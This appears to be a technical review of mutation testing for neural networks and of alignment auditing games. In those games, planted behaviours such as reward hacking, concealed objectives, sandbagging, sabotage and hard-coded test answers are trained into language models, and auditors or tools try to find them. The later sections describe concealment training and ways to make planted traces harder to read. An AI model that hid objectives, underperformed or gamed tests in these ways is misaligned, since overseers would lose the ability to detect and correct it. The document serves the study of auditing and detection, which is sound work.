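Ahmed and colleagues used three collections of real faults to choose which operators and strengths to keep, then checked the choice on a fourth. This selection reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6% while keeping resistance and realism at typical levels. But the resistance formula would also give a high score to a mutant with no real effect, since a few answers go from right to wrong in any retraining. A developer should therefore apply the formula only to mutants that a statistical test can distinguish from the original.

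The saving is useful, but the method is still slow. Ahmed and colleagues cite an experiment in which generating and analysing DeepCrime mutants for one small digit classifier took more than 123 hours. If the time fell in proportion to the number of mutants, the same work would still take about 55 hours.

Grouping similar mutants can also save time, but it makes the mutation score less accurate. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) reports that grouping mutants gave a 35% speed-up with an average error of about 2% in the mutation score, while grouping neurons gave a 70% speed-up with an error of about 27%. A later method in *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (2025) gave a 28% speed-up with an error of 0.72%. The 14 models used to test it had between thousands and millions of weights, far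 fewer than a current language model.

*Learning Model Mutations From Faults in Deep Learning* (2026) proposes replacing the fixed list of post-training operators with changes learned from faults. If this works, developers could get realistic mutants without repeated retraining.

### An illustration with a fine-tuned language model

Mutation testing is more practical for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because every mutant can start from the same pre-trained model. In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 examples, 1,000 of which show the assistant refusing a harmful request. The developer wants to know whether the release tests would reveal the damage if a data-cleaning script mistakenly deleted some of the refusals. The tests consist of 2,000 general questions, whose average score decides whether the release goes ahead, and 200 harmful requests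 that the model should refuse.

1. The developer fine-tunes the model on the full data five times, changing only the random seed. These clean retrains serve as the originals.
2. The developer creates four mutants by removing 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the refusals. Ordinary examples take their place, so that training lasts equally long. Each mutant also gets five training runs.
3. All 25 checkpoints answer both parts of the suite.
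4. The developer compares each mutant's five results with the five clean ones, using DeepCrime's rule.

Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 0.4 points for the general questions and 0.8 points for the harmful requests, and the average results are as follows.

| Refusals removed | General score | Harmful requests refused | Killed by general score? | Killed by harmful requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
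| None (clean retrains) | 82.0% | 96.0% | | |
| 25% | 82.1% | 95.5% | No | No |
| 50% | 81.9% | 94.0% | No | Yes |
| 75% | 82.0% | 90.0% | No | Yes |
| 100% | 81.8% | 80.0% | No | Yes |

The harmful requests kill three of the four mutants, but the general score kills none, so a developer who relied on that score would have released a model trained without any refusals.

The result for the mutant trained with 25% of the refusal examples deleted is harder to interpret, because the deletion may have done no harm or the test may be too weak to detect the harm. With five seeds per group, a drop in refusals must reach about 1.2 points to be significant. With 20 seeds, about 0.5 points would be enough, but the experiment would take 100 fine-tuning runs instead of 25.

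A check that takes less compute is to run several thousand other harmful requests on the existing 25 checkpoints. This larger set serves as the reference, as the training data does in DeepCrime. If it shows a drop at 25%, the original 200 requests failed to detect a real fault. Otherwise, the developer should leave this mutant out of the score.

The developer can test for other mistakes in the same way, for example by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some training pairs or by making the training steps too large. Each new fault needs its own training runs, but the developer can reuse the same clean retrains as the originals.

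## How often are behaviours planted in language models found?

In a blind test called an auditing game, one team trains a specific behaviour into a language model, and a second team or an automated investigator has to name it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can calculate a detection rate, much as mutation testing scores a set of tests by the share of deliberately introduced bugs they catch.

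An auditor and a developer comparing checkpoints both look for an effect of fine-tuning that nobody has described to them. But the developer has the earlier checkpoint and can ignore any habit that both versions share. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave their investigator only the altered model. If the model flatters its users, the investigator cannot tell whether somebody planted the flattery or the original model did it too.

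Auditing games also tend to use models given extra training to conceal the planted behaviour, which makes it harder to find than an accidental regression of the same size. But an auditor, unlike a developer, usually knows there is something to find.

### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scores its answers, known as reward hacking, and not to reveal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors found it. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the same people cannot play again once they know the answer.

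Automated investigators can repeat a game as often as necessary. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the model from the 2025 game, search its training data and examine its activations. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped looking. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Access to the activations and training data was key to success, and a developer checking its own update has both. Anthropic used this game while developing the investigator, so the rates may not be typical.

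Researchers told a second agent in the same project which behaviour to look for, and it wrote a test for that behaviour. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The two agents worked on different models, so the gap between 88% and 13% only roughly indicates how much harder it is to find a behaviour without a description.

### Fifty-six models with 14 behaviours

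AuditBench covers 14 behaviours, many more than the 2025 game. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways:

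- Transcripts: the model learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour.
- Documents: the model learned from 40,000 invented documents, which described how evaluators had found the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. It then behaved that way when its system prompt said that it was PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either lighter or stronger concealment training. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of concealment training give 56 models. In a March 2026 summary, they report that without concealment training, the models trained on transcripts admitted to the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. The stronger concealment training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

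The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

This scoring is generous because an investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An investigator that knew the 14 behaviours and listed ten at random would succeed 71% of the time. The real investigator did not have the list, but flattery is an easy guess about any chatbot. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so AuditBench cannot be used to measure a false alarm rate.

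### Success with each tool

In all 13 set-ups, the investigator could chat with the model and add to its system prompt. In 12 of them, the investigator also had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | What it adds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The investigator writes the start of the model's answer, has the model write the user's message, or has it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
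| Automated text completion | A helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | The same | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The same | 51.6% |
| Petri | Summaries of 50 conversations from a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Answers from the model while a change to its activations pushes it towards honesty | 22.3% |
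| Four other tools that use activations | Sparse autoencoders, another form of steering, and two ways of turning activations into words | About 38–39% on average |

The last figure follows from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for all five activation tools. The standard error of each rate is about 1.6 points even if all 896 runs are independent, so prefilling, user sampling and text completion made no clear difference when the investigator wrote its own prompts. They raised the success rate by 16 to 23 points when a helper model wrote the prompts. Trying many varied inputs therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of technique.

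### Differences between behaviours and training methods

The averages hide large differences between behaviours. The table compares chat alone with chat plus another tool.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Chat alone | With another tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds help that might harm animals | All four versions | 60 of 64 runs | Petri: 37 of 64 |
| Defers to users who are wrong | All four versions | 17 of 64 | Petri: 41 of 64 |
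| Opposes AI regulation | Documents, lighter concealment | 1 of 16 | Sparse autoencoder: 8 of 16; automated text completion: 15 of 16 |
| Praises Anthropic researchers | Documents, lighter concealment | Rarely | Automated user sampling: 15 of 16 |

Petri made the investigator much better at finding one behaviour and much worse at finding another, which its overall rate of 30.9% does not show. User sampling, which has the model write messages as a user, worked on the model that praises Anthropic researchers because some of these users said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew which context to try. None of the activation tools helped with this behaviour. The results for the AI regulation model may somewhat overstate how well the tools work, since Sheshadri and colleagues used that model while developing them.

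The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Across tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on document models with lighter concealment and 22.2% on transcript models with stronger concealment. On those transcript models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

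Automated text completion found the planted behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document models with lighter concealment and 82.6% with stronger concealment. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% on transcript models. The method asks a model to continue plain text, which suits models that learned their behaviour from documents. Most developers fine-tune chat models on example conversations, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to them.

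### Evidence that the investigator did not use

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator name the behaviour, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they ran each tool without the investigator and asked another model whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but hardly improved the investigator's success rate.

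One cause was that the investigator made poor use of its tools. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. It also used prefilling badly, often making the model begin with words the model would probably have said anyway.

Other tools distracted the investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to check ideas taken from Petri. Honesty steering made some models report faults they did not have, which led the investigators to pursue false leads.

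The investigator also misread good evidence. One model becomes far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for sycophancy. For a model that hard-codes the answers to test cases, a sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

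A stronger investigator might make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may rely less on a helper model to write their prompts. For now, a developer with a list of differences between two checkpoints could still reach the wrong conclusion, even if the list includes the important regression.

### An accidental fault in the same models

Some AuditBench models also had an unplanned regression, in which they continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by having a language model check 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for unplanned behaviours. The fault appeared in 2,240 transcripts, all but five of them from models with the stronger concealment training.

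The cause was a mistake in the training data. About 11% of the examples for that stage trained the model to imitate a user's message instead of the assistant's. In a targeted test, the worst-affected model wrote a false user message in 66.3% of its responses, while the original Llama never did. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments, so the success rates above come from the corrected models.

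The investigator's score could not reflect this fault, because a run succeeded only if the investigator named the planted behaviour. A developer with the original Llama could probably have found the fault by comparing a few dozen answers. After the retraining, Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of the corrected models with the original. They found no more false user messages, but the models sometimes invented facts or went off topic.

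### False alarms on harmless models

Auditing games that include harmless models show how often auditors raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on an easier task, detecting models that were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal what they did. A person working with an automated agent identified three such models and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

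### Was the planted behaviour there?

A detection rate is meaningful only if the planting worked. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of their 56 models showed its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did. This is a weak test, since a model that shows a behaviour in 10% of conversations would pass if the original showed it in 2%.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a higher one. They screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama, and registered two criteria in advance:

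- On prompts designed to trigger the behaviour, the model must show it more than 50% of the time.
- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the original Qwen3-14B must be above 20 percentage points.

Only seven of the 13 models met both.

| Met the criteria | Did not meet them |
|---|---|
| Opposes AI regulation | Defers to users who are wrong |
| Withholds help that might harm animals | Flatters users |
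| Praises Anthropic researchers | Promotes itself |
| Invents citations | Favours Russia's interests |
| Seeks an emotional bond with users | Writes reward functions that are easy to cheat |
| Defends the dignity of objects | Hides messages about AI welfare in synthetic data |
| Hard-codes answers to test cases | |

A model that fails the screen may still have the behaviour. Suppose a model shows a behaviour on 60 of 100 prompts and the original model shows it on 30. The difference is 30 points, but its confidence interval runs from about 17 to 43, so the model fails even though the behaviour is twice as common as in the original.

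The prompts and the judging model also affect the result. AuditBench describes its flattery as sensible and appropriate, but Kane and colleagues told their judge to look for unwarranted praise of poor work. A model could therefore flatter its users as intended and still fail the judge's test. Among the Llama models, flattery and self-promotion were among the behaviours the investigator found most reliably through chat alone.

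### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane and colleagues used the seven remaining models to test their own detection method. They reasoned that a model which already shows a behaviour in some hidden context should need less training to show it everywhere. An auditor fine-tunes the suspect model and a control model on examples of the behaviour, letting only a random share p of the trainable weights change. If p is too large, both models learn the behaviour, and if it is too small, neither does, but at a suitable value only the suspect model learns it well.

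This experiment used Qwen3-14B, the checkpoint the seven models were made from, as the control. The 200 training examples showed a behaviour related to the planted one. For the model that invents citations, the examples added a false author to a paper whose real author was given in the prompt. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B did, and the difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the trainable weights could change.

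Seven successes out of seven are encouraging but do not establish a high detection rate. A method that detects only 65% of such models would still detect all seven about 5% of the time. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established false positive or false negative rates.

The experiment also lacks a control to test whether a model that has already been through unusual fine-tuning learns any odd behaviour faster than the original. The researchers could have trained each AuditBench model on behaviours unrelated to its own, as they did with five smaller models they had made themselves. When training could change only 5% of the weights, four of those five learned their own planted behaviour almost as fully as with unrestricted training, but did not learn the other models' behaviours.

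The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B falsely claim to have run code, but in roughly a million attempts had found none that made it lash out at users. Kane and colleagues divided the score after limited fine-tuning by the score after unrestricted fine-tuning. With p at 5%, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0 for lashing out.

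For a developer, the main limitation is that the auditor has to supply examples of the behaviour, so the method can test a new checkpoint only for behaviours the auditor already suspects. The AuditBench experiments took about 72 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or roughly ten hours per model.

### Counting weak plants as misses

Kane and colleagues tried their method only on the seven models that passed the screen, and it detected all seven. Including the six that failed would have lowered the detection rate from 100% to 54% (7/13) if the method had detected none of them, or to 77% (10/13) if it had detected three.

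In general, let s be the share of models in which the behaviour is strong, a the detection rate for those models and b the rate for the rest. The overall rate is:

detection rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Leaving out the weak plants can raise or lower the result, as two invented investigators show.

| | Found among 7 strong | Found among 6 weak | Rate for all 13 | Rate for the strong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
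| Investigator A | 6 | 0 | 46% | 86% |
| Investigator B | 3 | 5 | 62% | 43% |

Investigator B might guess common faults such as flattery, which happen to be among the weakly planted behaviours. B would then look better than investigator A if all 13 models are counted, but much worse if only the models with strongly planted behaviours are.

The Qwen screening cannot correct AuditBench's published rates for Llama. If seven in 13 of the Llama models had strongly planted behaviours and the investigator never found a weakly planted one, its success rate could not exceed 54%, but its rate with automated text completion was 58.0%. Either more of the Llama behaviours are strongly planted or the investigator found some of the weak ones. Someone would have to screen the Llama models in the same way to find out which.

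A model that never shows its planted behaviour should not count as a miss, because there is nothing to find. But a weak behaviour that goes undetected should count, since many silent regressions are weak. An update that raised the rate of a dangerous failure from one prompt in 1,000 to three would fall far short of both of Kane and colleagues' criteria. Researchers could avoid choosing which models to count by measuring how often each model shows its behaviour and reporting the detection rate at each level, much as DeepCrime reports the smallest fault that a test set detects.

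## Where does fault injection fail for learned systems?

A high mutation score is reassuring only if tests that catch injected faults also catch accidental ones. In ordinary software, engineers justify this step with two hypotheses from the 1970s. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so a real fault is a small departure from the right program. The coupling hypothesis is that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple faults also catch most complex ones. The argument runs as follows:

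1. Most real faults are small, or combinations of small ones.
2. Mutation tools can make small faults of a similar kind.
3. Tests that catch small faults also catch most combinations of them.
4. Tests with a high mutation score will therefore catch most real faults.

Suppose a shop delivers free on orders of £50 or more, including 20% tax. A mutation tool changes "£50 or more" to "more than £50". A test with an order of exactly £50 kills this mutant, but a test with an order of £100 does not. Suppose a programmer instead makes the mistake of comparing the price before tax with the limit. The £50 order costs only £41.67 before tax, so the customer is charged for delivery and the first test fails. The £100 test still passes. The test that kills the mutant also catches the programmer's mistake, even though the two faults are different.

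Experiments on ordinary programs support the argument. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites studies of Java projects and of Google's own code in which tests that killed mutants also tended to detect real faults. Each premise of the argument needs separate support for neural networks.

### Is the training data part of the program?

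Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, argue that neither hypothesis carries over easily, partly because the line between program and test is blurred. They compare machine learning to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and revise the program until enough of them pass. The training algorithm acts as the programmer, the model is the program and the training examples are the tests. On this view, a tool that mislabels training examples is changing the tests, whereas an ordinary mutation tool changes only the program.

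Only fault-injection operators that alter a finished model clearly fit the classical scheme, but some of these produce unrealistic faults, such as a duplicated layer or a swapped activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output). Training follows a fixed procedure that never suddenly makes such changes.

One possible reply is that training examples are more like a specification than a test suite, because they state which output should follow from which input. Training turns them into a model, much as a compiler turns source code into a program. Mislabelling an example is then a fault in the source, and injecting that fault is ordinary mutation testing, since the separate test set stays the same. This reply is convincing for a developer who wants to know whether the release tests would reveal a broken data-cleaning script, because such a script can damage the training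 data without changing the tests.

However, the reply does not show that real faults are small or that simple faults are coupled to complex ones. Panichella and Liem point out that "close to correct" has no clear meaning for a trained model. Developers do not want a perfect score on the training data, because it usually means the model has memorised the examples, and a perfect score on the test set does not guarantee the intended behaviour. A serious fault may also consist of many parts that each look harmless. For example, nobody can tell from a single record that a hospital's records underrepresent some patients.

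The coupling hypothesis is the idea that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. It is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody has settled what counts as a simple fault in one. One wrong training setting can change every weight, while blocking a neuron may have a large effect or none, depending on the neuron.

Panichella and Liem also observe that machine-learning developers tend to replace a model rather than edit it, which is like asking a new team to rewrite a program. Fine-tuning is closer to editing because the new checkpoint starts from the old weights. But a small change in the weights can still change behaviour greatly, as emergent misalignment shows, so the first premise remains doubtful for fine-tuned models too.

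### Comparing mutants with 86 real faults

Researchers can test coupling directly by checking whether the inputs that expose a mutant also expose a real fault. Ahmed and colleagues did this for 86 faults in image, text and other classifiers, with a faulty and a fixed version for each. They left out faults that crash the program. The remaining faults included wrong activation functions, badly chosen training settings, unsuitable loss functions and poor training data.

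They made mutants from each fixed version with DeepCrime, before training, and with DeepMutation++, after it. They trained the faulty version, the fixed version and each DeepCrime mutant five times, and mutated the five fixed models with DeepMutation++. Each mutant or faulty model was paired with one of the fixed models. For every test item t, they calculated a killing probability: the share of pairs in which the fixed model is right and the other model is wrong. Let m(t) be this probability for the mutant and f(t) the probability for the real fault. They then calculated two measures:

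coupling strength = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ m(t)

overlap = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ max(m(t), f(t))

Coupling strength is the extent to which items that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Overlap is stricter, because it also falls when the real fault shows up on items that do not expose the mutant. Here is an invented example with four test items:

| Item | Mutant, m | Real fault, f | Smaller | Larger |
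|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Coupling strength is 1.0 / 1.6 = 0.63, and overlap is 1.0 / 3.0 = 0.33. Item C lowers only the overlap, because the fault shows up there and the mutant does not.

Ahmed and colleagues calculated the median for each operator across the faults it could be applied to. The table gives approximate values.

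| Mutants | Median coupling strength | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Made before training (18 operators) | Above 0.50 for most, 0.60 for the best | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Made after training, weights and neurons (5 operators) | Up to 0.50 | Up to 0.18 |
| Made after training, layers (3 operators) | Lower | Mostly lower, in one case close to 0 |

Even for the best operators, about 40% of the mutant's effect fell outside the real fault's effect. Low overlap means that a mutant and a real fault mostly change different answers. A test set can still detect a fault when overlap is low, because it needs only enough of the affected items to reveal a drop.

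DeepCrime's mutants, which are made before training, were more realistic by both measures. Ahmed and colleagues compared them with two sets of DeepMutation++ mutants, one made with default settings and one with increasingly large changes. DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64. The differences from both sets were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The counts are slightly inflated because Ahmed and colleagues awarded ties to DeepCrime, and the medians for some faults were probably tied at zero.

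The comparison may favour DeepCrime for reasons other than realism. DeepMutation++ discarded any mutant whose quality fell below a threshold, so its mutants may have been milder, and even a realistic mild mutant has little overlap with a severe fault. DeepCrime's operators also came partly from faults reported on Stack Overflow and GitHub, and most of the test faults came from the same two sites.

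### Data faults and perfect scores

Results were weaker for the 19 faults in training data, such as missing values, duplicates and outliers, than for faults in the training program. Coupling was lower, and overlap stayed below 0.4. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operators, which only partly imitate such problems. This matters for fine-tuning, where the developer often changes the data and little else.

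In other cases, the test could not detect a mutant's effect because every model scored the same. For one classifier with only 20 training examples, all the DeepCrime mutants reached 100% accuracy, while the version with the real fault stayed at about 60%. Three other faults involved the same artificial dataset, which was so easy that almost every mutant scored 100%. DeepCrime discards mutants that it cannot distinguish from the original, so in cases like these it may leave few or none to study.

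For some of these faults, Ahmed and colleagues still saw a difference in the loss, which reflects how confident a model is as well as whether it is right. They recommend combining accuracy with loss, confidence and results for each class, and suggest checking before any mutation that the test can register a change. A developer could apply this advice to language models by recording the probability of the right answer, which may fall before the answer changes.

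### Why coupling can look too strong

A real fault that ruins a model will seem coupled to almost any mutant. Suppose a fault makes a ten-class classifier guess at random. The faulty model fails about 90% of the items that the fixed model gets right, so nearly every item that exposes a mutant also exposes the fault. Coupling strength is then roughly 0.9 or higher, even for an unrelated mutant. If the mutant fails only 5% of those items, the overlap is about 0.05 / 0.9, or 0.06. Ahmed and colleagues report several faults with high coupling and low overlap. Coupling figures from severe faults probably overstate how well mutants would represent silent regressions, which are milder.

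Retraining noise can also produce coupling. A classifier gets some hard items right after one training run and wrong after the next. These items will sometimes expose any mutant and any real fault, which raises both measures. Removing the validation data was among the operators with the highest coupling, although this usually changes a model little unless the developer uses that data to decide when to stop training. The comparison doesn't include retrained copies of the fixed version as mutants, which would show how much coupling noise alone produces.

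All 86 faults came from classifiers with 3 to 29 layers, built with Keras and TensorFlow, and none came from a language-model checkpoint. The figure of 0.6 therefore doesn't show whether tests that catch deliberately deleted refusals would also catch an accidental rise in sycophancy.

### How real are the real faults?

The study also depends on the quality of the fault collections. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked 305 faults from five collections, three of which Ahmed and colleagues also used. They set four conditions:

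- The faulty code matches the original report.
- The fix matches the one in the report.
- The training data is the data that the report mentions.
- The training data is realistic, not just random numbers, for example.

Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all four. In the three shared collections, the figure was 42 of 142, or 30%.

About 84% of the faults came from Stack Overflow, where people often post only part of their code and describe the problem vaguely. The people who built the collections had to fill in the gaps, and sometimes they made other changes too. In one case, a developer's digit classifier was only 10% accurate, no better than guessing. The accepted answer identified a probable typo, and correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. The version in the collection also changed two activation functions and the batch size. Jahangirova and colleagues consider such cases not very different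 from mutation by hand. If so, a study that compares mutants with these faults is partly comparing two kinds of artificial fault.

Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults by running the faulty and fixed versions 20 times each. For one collection of faults, in which arrays have incompatible sizes, they dropped the two conditions about data because the data is irrelevant to those faults. They reproduced 49 of the 90 (54%). Ahmed and colleagues report a figure of 52% from a 2024 version of the study.

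Of the 49 reproduced faults, 29 came from the collection of array-size faults, which are not silent because they produce an error message. Jahangirova and colleagues reproduced only 20 of the 46 faults in the other four collections. In nine of the failed reproductions, the fixed version did not perform significantly better than the faulty one, so the supposed fault had no measurable effect.

To measure coupling for language models, researchers would need similar pairs of faulty and fixed checkpoints. The accidental fault in the AuditBench models, which made them write the user's next message, would be a good candidate because their developers found the cause and corrected the training data. Researchers could inject simple faults into the corrected data, train several models on each version, and check whether the prompts that expose the mutants also expose the original fault, using clean retrains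 as a control. One fault would not support a general conclusion, but a few dozen would give developers a first estimate.

### Several mistakes at once

Real faults often combine several mistakes. Jahangirova and colleagues found that 38% of the faults they analysed involved more than one change, and one involved 13. Existing mutation tools inject one change at a time. The researchers compared each fault with DeepCrime's operators and found that the tool could fully reproduce only 20% of them, even if applied repeatedly. Leaving out the array-size faults and a collection whose software DeepCrime does not support raises this to 43%.

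Two mistakes in training can partly cancel out, so tests that catch each mistake alone may miss the combination, contrary to the coupling hypothesis. Suppose a developer accidentally halves the size of the training steps and doubles their number. Each mistake alone might lower the average score enough to fail a test. Together, they might leave the average unchanged, so the test passes, but still damage a skill that it doesn't cover.

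A developer could inject pairs of faults, but 24 operators form 276 pairs, and each pair has its own settings and needs repeated training. Jahangirova and colleagues suggest starting with the combinations that occur most often in real faults.

### Mutants hidden by retraining noise

In ordinary software, some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. Engineers call these equivalent mutants and leave them out of the mutation score. For example, changing "stop when the counter equals 10" to "stop when the counter is at least 10" has no effect if the counter rises by one each time.

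Retraining makes it harder to distinguish models with an injected fault from those without one, because models trained without the fault also differ from one another. Tambon and colleagues compare the problem to a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program.

The mutation score can depend substantially on which survivors count. Suppose a test set kills 30 of 50 mutants, giving a score of 60%. If 12 of the 20 survivors are no worse than an ordinary retrain, they should be excluded, which raises the score to 30/38, or 79%. In ordinary software, an engineer can often tell whether a survivor is faulty by reading the code. With a neural network, this takes more training runs or a larger test set, and a very small fault may remain uncertain even then.

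Removing every mutant that is hard to distinguish from the original leaves only those with obvious effects, while silent regressions are often small. This makes the score more reliable, but it covers fewer of the faults that a developer is likely to miss. Reporting uncertain mutants separately, with the smallest loss the experiment could have detected, avoids counting them as successes or failures.

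### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planted behaviours in language models have a different weakness. Researchers usually plant them by fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject, which can leave signs of that subject throughout the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such signs in 33 model organisms:

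| Planted behaviour | Organisms |
|---|---|
| States false facts learned from invented documents | 20 |
| Gives harmful advice after narrow training on bad advice | 6 |
| Hides a word and gives hints about it | 6 |
| Likes cats after training on number sequences | 1 |

The Activation Difference Lens took the average activation difference between each organism and its original model on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, and turned it into words. Although the texts were unrelated to the training, typically 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to it. For the model that liked cats, the words included "cat" and "kitty". Steering a model with the average difference also made its text resemble the training data.

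Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had identified at least the broad subject or behaviour.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
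| Activation results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues think that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking whatever the text. In a test on three models, they replaced this part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. All three got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The third had changed so much that replacing any part of its activations caused damage.

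Broad fine-tuning left a weaker trace in models adapted to a wider field, and little or no trace in models trained for general conversation. A method that reads activations may therefore detect most narrowly fine-tuned model organisms and still miss a regression caused by an ordinary update with varied data. Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten organisms of the same four kinds, so its ten successes may partly reflect the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves.

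The size of this effect depends on the method. Comparing written answers does not use activations, though narrow training may also make its subject appear in unrelated answers. The AuditBench investigator did not have the original model, so it could not compute activation differences.

### Making model organisms more natural

Minder and colleagues propose mixing unrelated text into the training data, so that the examples no longer share one subject. They tried this with 40,000 documents containing false facts and up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2.

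Mixing also made the models absorb the false facts less well, with the largest effect in Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer documents did the same. A lower detection rate may therefore mean a weaker trace, a weaker behaviour, or both, so researchers have to measure the behaviour again after changing the training recipe.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, add further requirements. A model organism should show the planted behaviour when it is supposed to, but it should also keep the original model's general abilities and produce natural-looking reasoning and activations. They make three recommendations:

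- Train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called DPO, instead of having the model imitate example answers.
- Avoid mixing in general chat data unless there is another reason to do so.
- Move the finished weights part of the way back towards the original.

The last step uses this formula, where q is between 0 and 1:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

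Wang and colleagues tried it on a Llama model trained to prefer aggressive treatment for young patients. With q at 0.8, the model chose the biased answer about as often as before and recovered some of its lost medical accuracy. With q at 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak to count as successfully planted.

Wang and colleagues' advice on chat data seems to contradict that of Minder and colleagues, but the experiments differed. Minder and colleagues mixed in ordinary web text to remove traces from activations. Wang and colleagues mixed in chat conversations, and the models' reasoning picked up the style of those conversations, such as more bullet points. Their medical models had almost no readable activation traces to begin with, so mixing could not have helped much.

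Wang and colleagues also found that artefacts can make a behaviour harder to detect. They re-examined 19 organisms from an earlier project using the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into words. The lens showed more about the planted behaviour in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In another collection, training had taught the models to answer only yes or no, so an auditor who asked for an explanation got none.

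Even within one experiment, medical organisms with a racial bias revealed more of it in their activations if they had better medical accuracy, while those with a gender bias revealed less if they were better at conversation. These correlations do not show that damage to a model causes the difference. But because they run in opposite directions, they rule out a simple correction, such as subtracting ten points from every detection rate to allow for artificial training. Testing a method on organisms made with several recipes would show how much its detection rate depends on the recipe.

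### What a missed fault proves

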